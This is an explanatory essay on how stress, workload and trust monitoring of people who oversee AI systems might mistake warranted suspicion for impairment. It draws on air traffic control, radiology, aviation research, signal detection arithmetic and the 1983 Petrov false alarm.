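# How stress and workload monitoring of people who oversee AI can misread justified suspicion

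## Who watches the overseers, and why it could go wrong

Operator monitoring estimates a person's state at work, such as how busy, tired, stressed or attentive they are, from sensors, behaviour or data about the task. Researchers have tried it on pilots, drivers and air traffic controllers, among others. Much of the work in those jobs now consists of supervising automation, and a growing number of people in other fields supervise AI systems. An overseer's job is to watch such a system and step in when it goes wrong. Monitoring can misread overseers because doubting the system is part of their job, and an overseer with good reason to doubt it may produce sensor readings much like those of one who is exhausted.

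Suppose an air traffic controller is working a busy sector with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant proposes letting one airliner climb through the altitude of another, and its display shows the two staying well apart. The controller notices that the second aircraft is moving faster than forecast. She leaves the proposal unanswered, measures the distance herself and calls the neighbouring sector. Then she begins rechecking proposals she accepted earlier. Meanwhile, a wristband detects a faster pulse, an eye tracker records her gaze moving back and forth between the radar picture and the assistant's panel, and the software logs that she is taking three times as long as usual to answer. The system computes a high strain reading from these signals and offers to hand some of her flights to the assistant.

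The reading may be accurate, since she is working harder than she was ten minutes ago. But it doesn't measure whether she is right about the forecast.

The scene is invented, but *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, a page on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, describes a project to build an assistant that would assess controllers' stress and attention and might raise the level of automation in response. Everyday air traffic control does not yet work this way. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025), which draws on its first author's experience as a tower controller, described projects to monitor controllers as still in testing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to introduce an AI tool called SMART in September 2026, but its purpose is to plan traffic ahead of time. Human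 controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the aviation magazine FLYING.

### What an overseer does

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or the norms of a profession. Intervening means acting on what monitoring finds, by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing a decision upwards. An organisation has to give somebody the role, train them for it and equip them to carry it out. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems.

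Some oversight roles demand more of the person than others. At minimum, the overseer takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A harder job is to spot wrong outputs while the system appears to be running normally, as a senior radiologist does when auditing an AI tool's findings on head scans. Harder still is to intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone, consistently enough that the person and machine together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

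*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, command of their own faculties (not being drunk or worn out, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Checking a machine properly takes time that overseers often do not have, so an overseer who slows down to do it will stand out in any log of how fast people work.

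### Why organisations want to measure them

The case for monitoring overseers rests on accidents. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Its design ruled out emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision and relied on the human operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards her phone, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

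The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and for lacking adequate ways to address their complacency about the automation. It recommended that the federal regulator check whether companies testing self-driving cars have adequate ways to monitor how engaged their operators are. The investigators' call to monitor the overseer is hard to fault on the facts of that case.

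Overload can be as dangerous as inattention. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach as the first cause. It lists further down the tower team's loss of situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on around them), which resulted from the high workload of handling helicopters and the airport's other local traffic from one position. AI played no part in this, but the NTSB also cited the lack of any process for assessing such risks in real time, a gap that operator monitoring might help to fill.

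Another problem is fatigue, which the International Civil Aviation Organization defines as a physiological state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by lost sleep, long hours awake, the body clock or workload. An expert panel cited that definition in its 2024 report to the FAA, whose roughly 13,000 air traffic controllers work around the clock. In an older survey, nearly two in ten controllers said they had made a significant error in the previous year, and over half of those blamed fatigue. The findings come from a 2011 draft described in *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015), an Associated Press report carried by Insurance Journal. The errors and their causes were self-reported, and the FAA has since mandated longer recovery periods between shifts, as the National Academies reported in 2025.

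An employer who asks people how they are doing may miss mental fatigue, which, as Grzeszczuk and colleagues point out, can build up without the person noticing. Even researchers living in a simulated lunar base, who had good reason to cooperate, were lax about filling in short reports on their own condition. Asking also interrupts the work. The usual test of situation awareness stops the task to question the operator about it, which isn't possible when a controller is handling live traffic. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives this as a reason to look for measures that run in the background.

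### What the monitors record

Monitoring can use scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity, and other sensors to measure heart rate, variation in the time between beats, and how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. Cameras can track where the eyes point, how they jump from place to place and how wide the pupils are. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* (2026) mentions Air-Guardian, a system that tracks pilots' eyes and assists them when their attention wavers. Behaviour logs need no sensor on the body. They can record response times, how many recommendations a person accepts or overrides, and how often that person opens the underlying data to check it.

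A system can also estimate strain from the surroundings alone. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, propose this for a sailor on a submarine who reviews an AI system's step-by-step reasoning about possible cyberattacks. Their rules set the load to "high" when, for instance, the boat is at periscope depth, more than fifteen other vessels are on the plot, or the boat has made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. As the estimated load rises, the AI system handles more alerts alone, and the sailor sees only the riskiest, with one step highlighted instead of the full reasoning. A sailor's private doubts do not raise the estimate, because it uses only the surroundings, but it still determines how much of the AI's reasoning the sailor can examine. Conklin and colleagues would keep every hidden item for later audit, and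 they present the link between surroundings and quality of review as a hypothesis to test.

All these data stand in for something that no sensor records directly. Usually that is *workload*, meaning how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task is taking up. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, sorted through 68 definitions of the term and found none that the field as a whole accepts. Several of the 68 treat workload as a ratio that changes from moment to moment:

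workload = mental resources the task requires ÷ mental resources the person has available

Some made-up numbers show why this matters. Say a controller's traffic requires 60 units of attention and she has 100 to give, for a workload of 0.6. If she is tired and has only 75 units left, the same traffic brings her to 0.8. If she is fresh but spends another 20 units checking the assistant's proposals, she is also at 0.8. The workload is the same in both cases and the reasons for it have nothing in common, so a monitor would need some further information to tell which of the two it had measured. (How well real instruments do at this depends on the sensor and the setting.)

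*Arousal* is bodily activation, visible in heart rate, sweating or pupil size, and it has many possible causes. According to the theory that Longo and colleagues summarise, people perform best at a middle level of arousal, with sleepiness below it and stress or anxiety above. The best level depends on the person and the task. It tends to be lower for complex tasks than for simple ones, and higher for familiar tasks than for new ones, so people can easily mistake a high level for a bad sign.

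*Adaptive automation* changes how much it does according to the situation or the operator's estimated state. The machine estimates the operator's condition and, if the estimate crosses a threshold, takes on tasks or offers to. It hands them back when the estimate falls again. This is appealing because operators get help when they need it and stay in practice the rest of the time. But USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, warns in a review that mismanaged transitions can be catastrophic.

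### What a reading can cost

A penalty here means any disadvantage to the overseer that results from a stress or workload reading, whether or not anyone intends it as punishment. It can take three forms.

Some systems use questionnaires, gaze, physiology or behaviour to compute a trust score, an estimate of how far a person trusts a machine. If a designer takes high trust as the goal, an overseer who keeps checking the machine will score badly, even with good reasons to check.

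Another response is to give the overseer less control over the machine. Having an assistant take over some flights relieves an exhausted controller, but a controller who doubts the assistant loses those flights to a system she no longer believes. In terms of the list that Faas and colleagues use, monitoring is meant to protect overseers' command of their own faculties, but this response reduces their power to change the outcome.

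The last is a mark against the person: a note in a file, removal from a shift, a referral for retraining, or blame after an accident. Grzeszczuk and colleagues, who favour monitoring, acknowledge the fear that employers will use such tools to "evaluate and eliminate operators". The expert panel on fatigue seems to have had a similar worry when it asked the FAA to track down breaches of its scheduling rules without punishing anyone for past ones. High workload doesn't have to count against the worker. In March 2026 an airliner hit a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport, killing two pilots. At least one of the two controllers in the tower had been doing several jobs. Two days later, when the investigation had barely begun, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, cautioned against "pointing fingers at controllers" (Michigan Public, 2026) and called the tower "a heavy workload environment".

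### The argument in four premises

Call suspicion *warranted* when the evidence and the stakes at the time justify it, whether or not a fault later turns up. The worry about monitoring overseers then comes down to four premises:

1. Warranted suspicion often shows up as more workload, higher arousal or more checking.
2. The instruments cannot reliably tell warranted suspicion from impairment or from groundless distrust.
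3. The machine, or the organisation behind it, treats the reading as a fault in the person.
4. The response costs that person influence or standing.

If all four hold in a workplace, monitoring can penalise overseers for doing their job. The argument needs all of them, and any could be false. Experienced overseers may stay calm when they suspect a fault and check no more than usual. A monitor that combines several kinds of data, including data about the AI system's own behaviour, may be able to distinguish a suspicious controller from a sleepy one. An organisation might treat a high reading as information about the traffic, the staffing or the machine, or it might send a second controller to help without penalising the first.

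The first two premises are about people and instruments, and experiments can test them. The other two depend on designers' and managers' choices, so they may hold in one control room but not in another. Neither a strong laboratory result nor one badly run workplace would therefore be enough to settle the question.

The argument holds even if strain readings are usually right. Most of them may well come from people who are simply overworked. But a controller can be both worn out and right about the forecast. She then needs relief, and somebody needs to look at the assistant. A system that responds to her fatigue by giving the assistant more flights reduces her workload but leaves the assistant unchecked.

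The harm could also spread beyond the person who is penalized. If checking the assistant reliably brings a lower score or an unwanted handover, controllers have a reason to check less. They may develop automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. Their pulses would slow and their response times would shorten, so the control room would appear to be running better even though controllers were checking the assistant less.

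## What suspicion is, and when it is warranted

In everyday speech, a suspicious overseer could be someone who dislikes machines, double-checks out of habit, or has noticed something odd and wants to know the cause. The argument about monitoring concerns the last of these. Whether a sensor could pick that person out depends on what suspicion is and how it affects people.

Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, found many articles on trust and distrust in automation but few on suspicion, so they reviewed work on it from psychology, communication, marketing and other fields. They define suspicion towards information technology as a "simultaneous state of cognitive activity, uncertainty, and perceived malintent" about information that an outside agent produces, sends, analyses or acts on electronically. They call it a state rather than a lasting trait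 because it comes and goes with the situation.

Uncertainty here means that the person is putting off deciding whether to trust the technology until they know more. Cognitive activity is the mental work of explaining what doesn't fit, for instance by thinking up other reasons for it. Perceived malintent is the thought that somebody may be using the technology against the person's interests. A person is suspicious in this sense only if all three are present.

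The definition led to a questionnaire of twenty statements, which people rate after a task. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the questionnaire in its account of a research programme for the US Air Force. One item on cognitive activity reads "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual."

### How it differs from distrust, caution and cynicism

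Distrust is a more settled judgement than suspicion. The air traffic controller in the earlier example is suspicious while she is still measuring distances. If she had concluded that the assistant's forecasts were bad and stopped reading them, she would distrust the assistant and have no reason to go on measuring. Bobko and colleagues argue that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it.

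A person can be cautious without doubting the case at hand. A controller might check every tenth proposal because the rules require it, and expect to find nothing wrong. A cynic doubts everything, even before seeing any evidence. Both might answer slowly and open the underlying data often, as a suspicious person might, so logs of their behaviour could look much the same.

The Air Force programme also produced a test of how prone people are to suspicion, and one of its scenarios distinguishes trusting, suspicious and paranoid responses. You are searching for something on your computer and it starts running slowly. A trusting person carries on. A suspicious person tries to think of reasons for the slowness, or worries that a hacker may be behind it. A paranoid person is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the machine down at once. On this account, paranoia lacks the uncertainty of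 suspicion, because a paranoid person has already decided, irrationally, that somebody means harm.

Among more than 500 students who took an early version of the test, those who scored high on proneness to suspicion also tended to score high on paranoia and neuroticism. An employer could therefore easily attribute an overseer's suspicion to temperament. That would sometimes be right, but a nervous person can still notice a real discrepancy.

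### Whether a faulty machine can have ill intent

The controller in the example thinks the forecast is wrong, not that anyone is trying to harm her. On a strict reading of Bobko and colleagues' definition, she is uncertain and busy but not suspicious.

Calhoun and colleagues attribute the ill intent to whoever is behind the technology, such as its developer, the organisation using it or a hacker. This suits their field, where the typical danger is a phishing email or a compromised computer, but it is a poorer fit for much of AI oversight. A model can produce a wrong answer without anyone intending it, for example because the world has changed since its training. Their 2014 definition also does not settle whether an AI system could itself have bad intentions.

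For overseers, it makes sense to widen the definition of suspicion to include the search for a hidden fault as well as for bad intent. An overseer who sees a strange output usually can't tell at first whether a bug or an intruder caused it, and has to look into both. Gaube and colleagues say overseers should detect both inaccurate outputs and malicious manipulation. But most of the experiments on suspicion told people about hackers or involved a human who might be lying, and the thought of an enemy may account for some of the effects, so their results may not fully apply to someone who merely suspects a bad forecast.

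### What suspicion does to behaviour

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) studied a situation close to the overseer's. They had 32 air force officers work through eight mission scenarios with an unmanned ground vehicle that might come under cyberattack. An automated "sentinel" was meant to warn of attacks, but in some scenarios it missed a real attack, and in others it gave a false alarm.

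The officers grew more suspicious even when an attack came without a warning. They looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. 17.2% of responses were less desirable, and the researchers classed 21.9% as over-reliance on the system. When the sentinel gave a false warning, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. A warning alone did not raise suspicion, but an attack and a warning together did. So the officers were reacting to the vehicle's behavior and not just to the alarm, which is desirable in an overseer.

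The sample is small. The percentages fit 11, 14 and 61 out of 64 responses, which would be the total for each kind of scenario if 32 officers each met two of that kind.

Across the experiment, more suspicious officers performed worse. But Gay and colleagues measured performance partly by how quickly the officers responded, so anyone who stopped to investigate lost points. The attacks may also have made the decisions harder and the officers more suspicious, in which case suspicion did not lower the scores. Some of the lost performance probably mattered, since a slow response to an attack can be dangerous. Gay and colleagues want operators to move through suspicion quickly and reach a good decision, and they note that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems.

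Premise 1 holds that warranted suspicion often shows up as more workload, higher arousal or more checking. These cases are decent evidence for the part about checking. Something really was wrong, and the officers' suspicion took the form of delay and extra searching, both of which a behaviour log would have recorded.

### Too busy to be suspicious

In theory, suspicion takes mental effort and so should raise workload, but a person who is already busy may have no effort to spare for it.

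Calhoun and colleagues studied suspicion in an experiment with 261 students. Each student chose routes for a military convoy while a computer system recommended one of three options. The training warned everyone that enemy agents might have hacked the system. The system always recommended the best route to some students, always the worst to others, and a mixture to the rest. The researchers also varied the students' workload. Some had all the time they wanted. Others had to calculate fuel needs by hand or decide within 15 seconds, and the busiest group had to do both.

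Bad advice made the students more suspicious, and a heavier load made them less so. Both effects were small, with the quality of the advice accounting for about 5% of the variation in suspicion scores and the load for about 3%. Consistently bad advice aroused the most suspicion, although the researchers had expected mixed advice to do so because it leaves people guessing. This result casts some doubt on the questionnaire, since a student who has seen the system pick the worst route every time has good reason to distrust it and little left to be uncertain about.

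The result on load is evidence against premise 1. If busy people suspect less, many of the highest workload readings will come from overseers who are too busy to doubt the machine. The researchers also expected a heavy load to weaken the effect of bad advice on suspicion, but they found no sign of this. They suggest that either their tasks were too easy to use up the students' attention or suspicion takes less effort than theorized. If suspicion takes little effort, a workload monitor may barely detect it.

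In preliminary findings from another study in the same programme, with 370 participants, suspicion rose at first, then levelled off and declined. A monitor that averages over a whole shift could miss it.

### Looking for suspicion in the body

Leanne Hirshfield, who co-wrote the three-part definition, has spent years trying to measure suspicion directly. Her main tool is functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines near-infrared light through the scalp and uses the returning light to track changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. In preliminary experiments, Hirshfield, Hirshfield and colleagues (2011) used fNIRS and scalp electrodes to look for signs that people trusted a computer.

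*Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions* (Hirshfield, 2014) describes a test that staged two computer malfunctions while people searched the web wearing fNIRS and skin conductance sensors. The cognitive and emotional changes correlated with how much suspicion and trust people reported. This is some support for premise 1, because the computer really was misbehaving. However, malfunctions are also annoying, and a correlation cannot show how much of the response came from suspicion and how much from frustration.

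*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) summarises a later experiment by Hirshfield's team that used a human partner. Participants made decisions in a survival exercise using information from a partner who was secretly working with the experimenters. Three brain regions were more active when participants had cause for suspicion than when the partner seemed trustworthy. A machine learning model identified suspicion with an average accuracy of 76% in people whose data was not used to train it.

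That accuracy counts against premise 2, the claim that instruments cannot tell warranted suspicion from impairment or groundless distrust. If a sensor can recognise suspicion, a monitoring system could treat it differently from fatigue. But the model only had to separate suspicion from trust. Activity in one of the three regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, is also a common marker of mental demand, so busy people and suspicious people may show similar activity there. The model also could not determine whether a suspicion was justified.

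Eloy and colleagues put 38 students in teams of two, with a scripted "AI" as the third member, and asked them to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. In rounds where the AI's placements were unreliable, the students trusted it less, felt worse, and took about 14 seconds longer when they overruled one of its placements. Their ratings of mental demand rose slightly, just short of statistical significance. Their self-rated arousal, on a scale from very sleepy to very active, did not rise.

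So the students took longer over the AI's mistakes but didn't report feeling any more worked up. Self-ratings may miss changes that a heart monitor would pick up, and students placing pins on a map had little to fear. An air traffic controller watching two aircraft converge has more reason to be afraid, but her pulse might rise whether or not she doubted the assistant.

Together, these studies support premise 1 for checking and slow responses, but the support is weak for workload and there is little for arousal. The brain studies need to be interpreted with particular care. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review, describes most such studies as exploratory or pilot work with small samples in highly controlled settings. It is still unknown whether their findings carry over from one kind of technology to another.

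### Warranted does not mean correct

None of these measurements shows whether a person ought to be suspicious. That depends on the evidence and the stakes at the time. Warranted suspicion can still be incorrect if there turns out to be no fault.

Whether suspicion is warranted doesn't depend on whether it turns out to be correct. Suppose an AI tool has missed a small bleed on two head scans since a software update, and a radiologist now rereads a similar scan that the tool has marked as clear. She finds no bleed, but her doubt was still warranted because of the earlier misses. Now suppose a colleague who rejects everything the tool produces rejects a faulty reading. He was correct, but he had no more reason to reject that reading than any other.

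Signal detection theory can be used to quantify an overseer's suspicion. Doubting a faulty output is a *hit*, accepting a faulty output is a *miss*, and doubting a sound output is a *false alarm*. How often each happens depends on two separate factors. *Sensitivity* is how well the overseer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the overseer needs before raising a doubt. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms.

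If an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are faulty, there are 100 faulty outputs and 9,900 sound ones. An overseer who catches 80% of the faults and doubts 5% of the sound outputs will doubt 80 outputs correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 14% of her doubts are right.

Although her record looks poor, her suspicion prevents more damage than it causes if a missed fault does as much damage as 100 needless checks. Counting each needless check as one unit of damage, her 20 misses did 2,000 units and her false alarms did 495, for a total of 2,495. If she had never doubted anything, the 100 missed faults would have done 10,000.

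She could do better by doubting more. The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this overseer, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Keep that fixed, and assume that the evidence from sound and faulty outputs follows two bell curves of equal width. The best criterion is then the point where the expected cost of accepting an output equals the expected cost of checking it:

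chance of a fault × 100 = chance that the output is sound × 1

Checking and not checking are equally good choices when the chance of a fault is 1 in 101. Since 1 output in 100 is faulty to begin with, she should check whenever the evidence is even slightly more likely to come from a faulty output than from a sound one. Until now she has been waiting for evidence about 2.7 times as likely to come from a faulty output.

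With the best criterion, she catches about 89% of the faults, doubts about 11% of the sound outputs and brings the cost down to about 2,130. But only about 8% of her doubts now prove right. The table compares her with other overseers who are equally able to tell a fault from a sound output and differ only in how readily they doubt.

| Policy | Faults caught (of 100) | Needless checks | Doubts that prove right | Total cost |
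|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never doubt | 0 | 0 | none raised | 10,000 |
| Doubt only on strong evidence | 45 | 45 | 50% | about 5,500 |
| The overseer in the example | 80 | 495 | 14% | 2,495 |
| Best criterion | 89 | about 1,065 | 8% | about 2,130 |
| Doubt everything | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 9,900 |

A manager who ranked these people by how often their doubts proved right would put the one who waits for strong evidence at the top, even though that overseer lets 55 faults through and costs more than twice as much as the best policy. Scoring doubts by outcome therefore penalizes people who follow the better policy. The mistake is easy to make because a log of doubts contains the false alarms but not the faults nobody noticed.

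The example's result depends above all on how much worse a missed fault is than a needless check. If it were only ten times as bad, the best policy would be to doubt just 1.5% of the sound outputs, and the overseer in the example would be too suspicious. The example also leaves out fatigue. Real overseers get tired, and if their sensitivity falls as they do, extra checking will help less than the table suggests.

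### The missile warning of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the best-known example of an overseer who doubted a machine. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

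In interviews years later, he explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing to back it up. Even so, he said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

His doubt fits two parts of Bobko and colleagues' definition, because he was uncertain and was working hard to explain a warning that didn't make sense. But he thought the computer was malfunctioning, not that anyone was using it to deceive him. A strict definition would therefore exclude this famous case of suspicion of a machine, which is a good reason to include hidden faults.

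The case also shows why the outcome can't determine whether suspicion is warranted. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have made a terrible mistake, but the three reasons he gave would have been just as good. Whether they were good enough is debatable. Both possible errors were extreme, since passing on a false warning could have helped start a nuclear war, and dismissing a true one would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond.

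Petrov said that his commander, General Yuri Votintsev, first praised him and promised a reward, and that he was later reprimanded for failing to write up the incident in the duty log. Popular accounts often say instead that the army reprimanded him for his decision. The paperwork may have been a pretext, but the evidence for that is mostly Petrov's own word. He never received the reward, and he believed that honouring him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system. He left the army early but denied that it had forced him out. The case is therefore weak evidence that organisations punish justified doubt, but it shows that an overseer can be right about the machine and still be reprimanded.

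No sensors recorded Petrov's state that night. He later compared the feeling to sitting on a hot frying pan, so a heart monitor would probably have shown a raised heart rate. It could hardly have shown whether he was afraid of the missiles or doubted the computer, and he had reason to do both.

### Whether "warranted" can excuse any doubt

If a doubt can be warranted without being correct, an overseer could defend any doubt by saying that it seemed reasonable at the time. This worry is serious because needless doubt does harm. In the table, doubting everything is almost as bad as doubting nothing. People can also pick up suspicion from each other. In a small experiment that Calhoun and colleagues report, with 31 people, participants grew more suspicious after a group discussion, especially when the researchers had planted someone in the group to voice suspicion. The discussion could make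 them more suspicious without anyone learning a new fact.

Others can check whether a suspicion is warranted because they can inspect the evidence for it. The controller can point to an aircraft moving faster than forecast, and the radiologist to two missed bleeds since the update. Petrov could point to five reported missiles and a blank radar. If a colleague looks at the same facts and finds them too weak, the doubt was not warranted, however sincere it was. This fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight, under which an overseer should intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Anyone can read the criteria and laws, and a professional can usually explain a judgment to another professional.

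An organisation can also test suspicion statistically over many outputs, because someone whose doubts have no basis will doubt sound outputs at the same rate as faulty ones. A cynic who rejects half of all outputs catches half of the faults, but also rejects 4,950 sound outputs and has a d′ of zero. To run this test, the organisation has to know which outputs were faulty, including the ones that nobody questioned.

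Experienced people sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is, and a rule that they must always produce evidence before checking would stop them from finding it. How much evidence they need depends on what they want to do. If missing a fault is 100 times as bad as spending the effort on one check, a 1% chance of a fault is enough to justify another check, and a hunch may well be enough to suggest a chance that high. If halting the whole system by mistake is 50 times as bad as spending that effort, the overseer would need to put the chance of a fault at one in three or more before halting it, and should have some evidence for that estimate.

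It is harder for overseers to point to evidence for a suspicion when the machine controls what they can see. If a submarine's display hides the faulty step in an AI's reasoning from a busy sailor, the sailor may have good reason to feel uneasy but be unable to point to the fault. A later audit could find it, but the sailor has to decide before then.

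## Trusting too much and trusting too little

An overseer can fail by accepting a machine's mistakes or by rejecting its good work. Most research on how people use automation is about the first failure. This research also provides the best argument for monitoring overseers, because people seem to check machines less when they are overloaded.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises four ways people relate to automation, first described by Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is the ordinary case, *misuse* is relying on automation too much, and *disuse* is relying on it too little. *Abuse* is the fault of whoever imposes automation without regard for the people it affects. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often cause disuse. A controller whose conflict warning keeps sounding for no reason soon learns to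 ignore it.

Automation bias is a kind of misuse that leads to *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots in highly automated cockpits in the 1990s, described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot reads the answer off the display instead of working it out from the instruments.

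Mosier and colleagues examined incident reports in a NASA aviation database. Among incidents where they suspected over-reliance on automation, 77% involved a probable failure of vigilance (sustained attention to rare and important signals). *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports this figure and describes the first experiment to demonstrate *complacency*, the habit of watching a reliable machine less closely than one should.

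In that experiment, non-pilots worked on a flight simulator. They detected more than 70% of engine faults when they monitored the engine by hand. When automation took over the monitoring and they had to catch its failures while also tracking a target and managing fuel, they caught far fewer. Their performance did not drop when watching the automation was their only task.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military to explain both complacency and automation bias as problems of attention, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts. Other researchers think people also over-rely on machines to save effort, or because they believe the machine knows better. The cause matters for monitoring because a sensor that detects overload might help someone whose attention is elsewhere, but would do little for someone who has plenty of time and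 believes the machine.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one of them, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was correct. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

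Those are very large effects, and the run of ten correct suggestions probably contributed to them. An older meta-analysis of clinical decision support, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that wrong advice made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. Romeo and Conti also describe experiments that found no automation bias. In some of these, people mainly followed advice that matched what they already believed.

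The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a national security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI system or a human analyst then usually gave a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The chance of switching after the AI's recommendation was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little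 about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But these figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) did count errors. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were similar in age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

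On these figures, the participants' main problem was relying too little on the AI. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep their own answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI. Following wrong advice is also ambiguous, because someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. In the practice rounds, the public sample identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets managed 77%.

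### What seventeen Army aviators did

If trust determined how people use automation, an organisation could predict how its overseers will use a machine by asking how much they trust it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether it does in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They studied 17 Army aviators, 16 of them men, at the US Army laboratory USAARL. The aviators had an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours.

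The aviators used a simulator that required them to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. Each completed four trials of about five minutes. Automation was available for every task, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators could turn it on at any time. Doing so unprompted counted as *delegation*, and doing so after a prompt, which appeared when their performance fell below a threshold, counted as *compliance*. *Reliance* was the total time the automation stayed on.

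Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on how readily they trust automation in general. During the trials they rated their workload on a sliding scale, and after each trial they rated their trust in the automation they had just used.

The automation helped, with scores about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time it was on. But it did not make the work feel any easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching it.

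Aviators who were generally inclined to trust automation also gave this automation higher trust ratings, but neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it. The automation's reliability didn't predict use either, even though it made about three times as many errors in some trials as in others. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both levels of reliability as good enough. Use varied more with the type of job. Aviators chose to turn the automation on in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but in only about 25 for each of the other two jobs.

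They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Their workload averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a real link between trust and use, and the two levels of reliability may have been hard to tell apart in five minutes. The study measured compliance as accepting help rather than accepting a wrong answer. The prompts appeared when an aviator was doing badly, and automation was associated with better scores, so a busy aviator who accepted was probably making a sensible choice.

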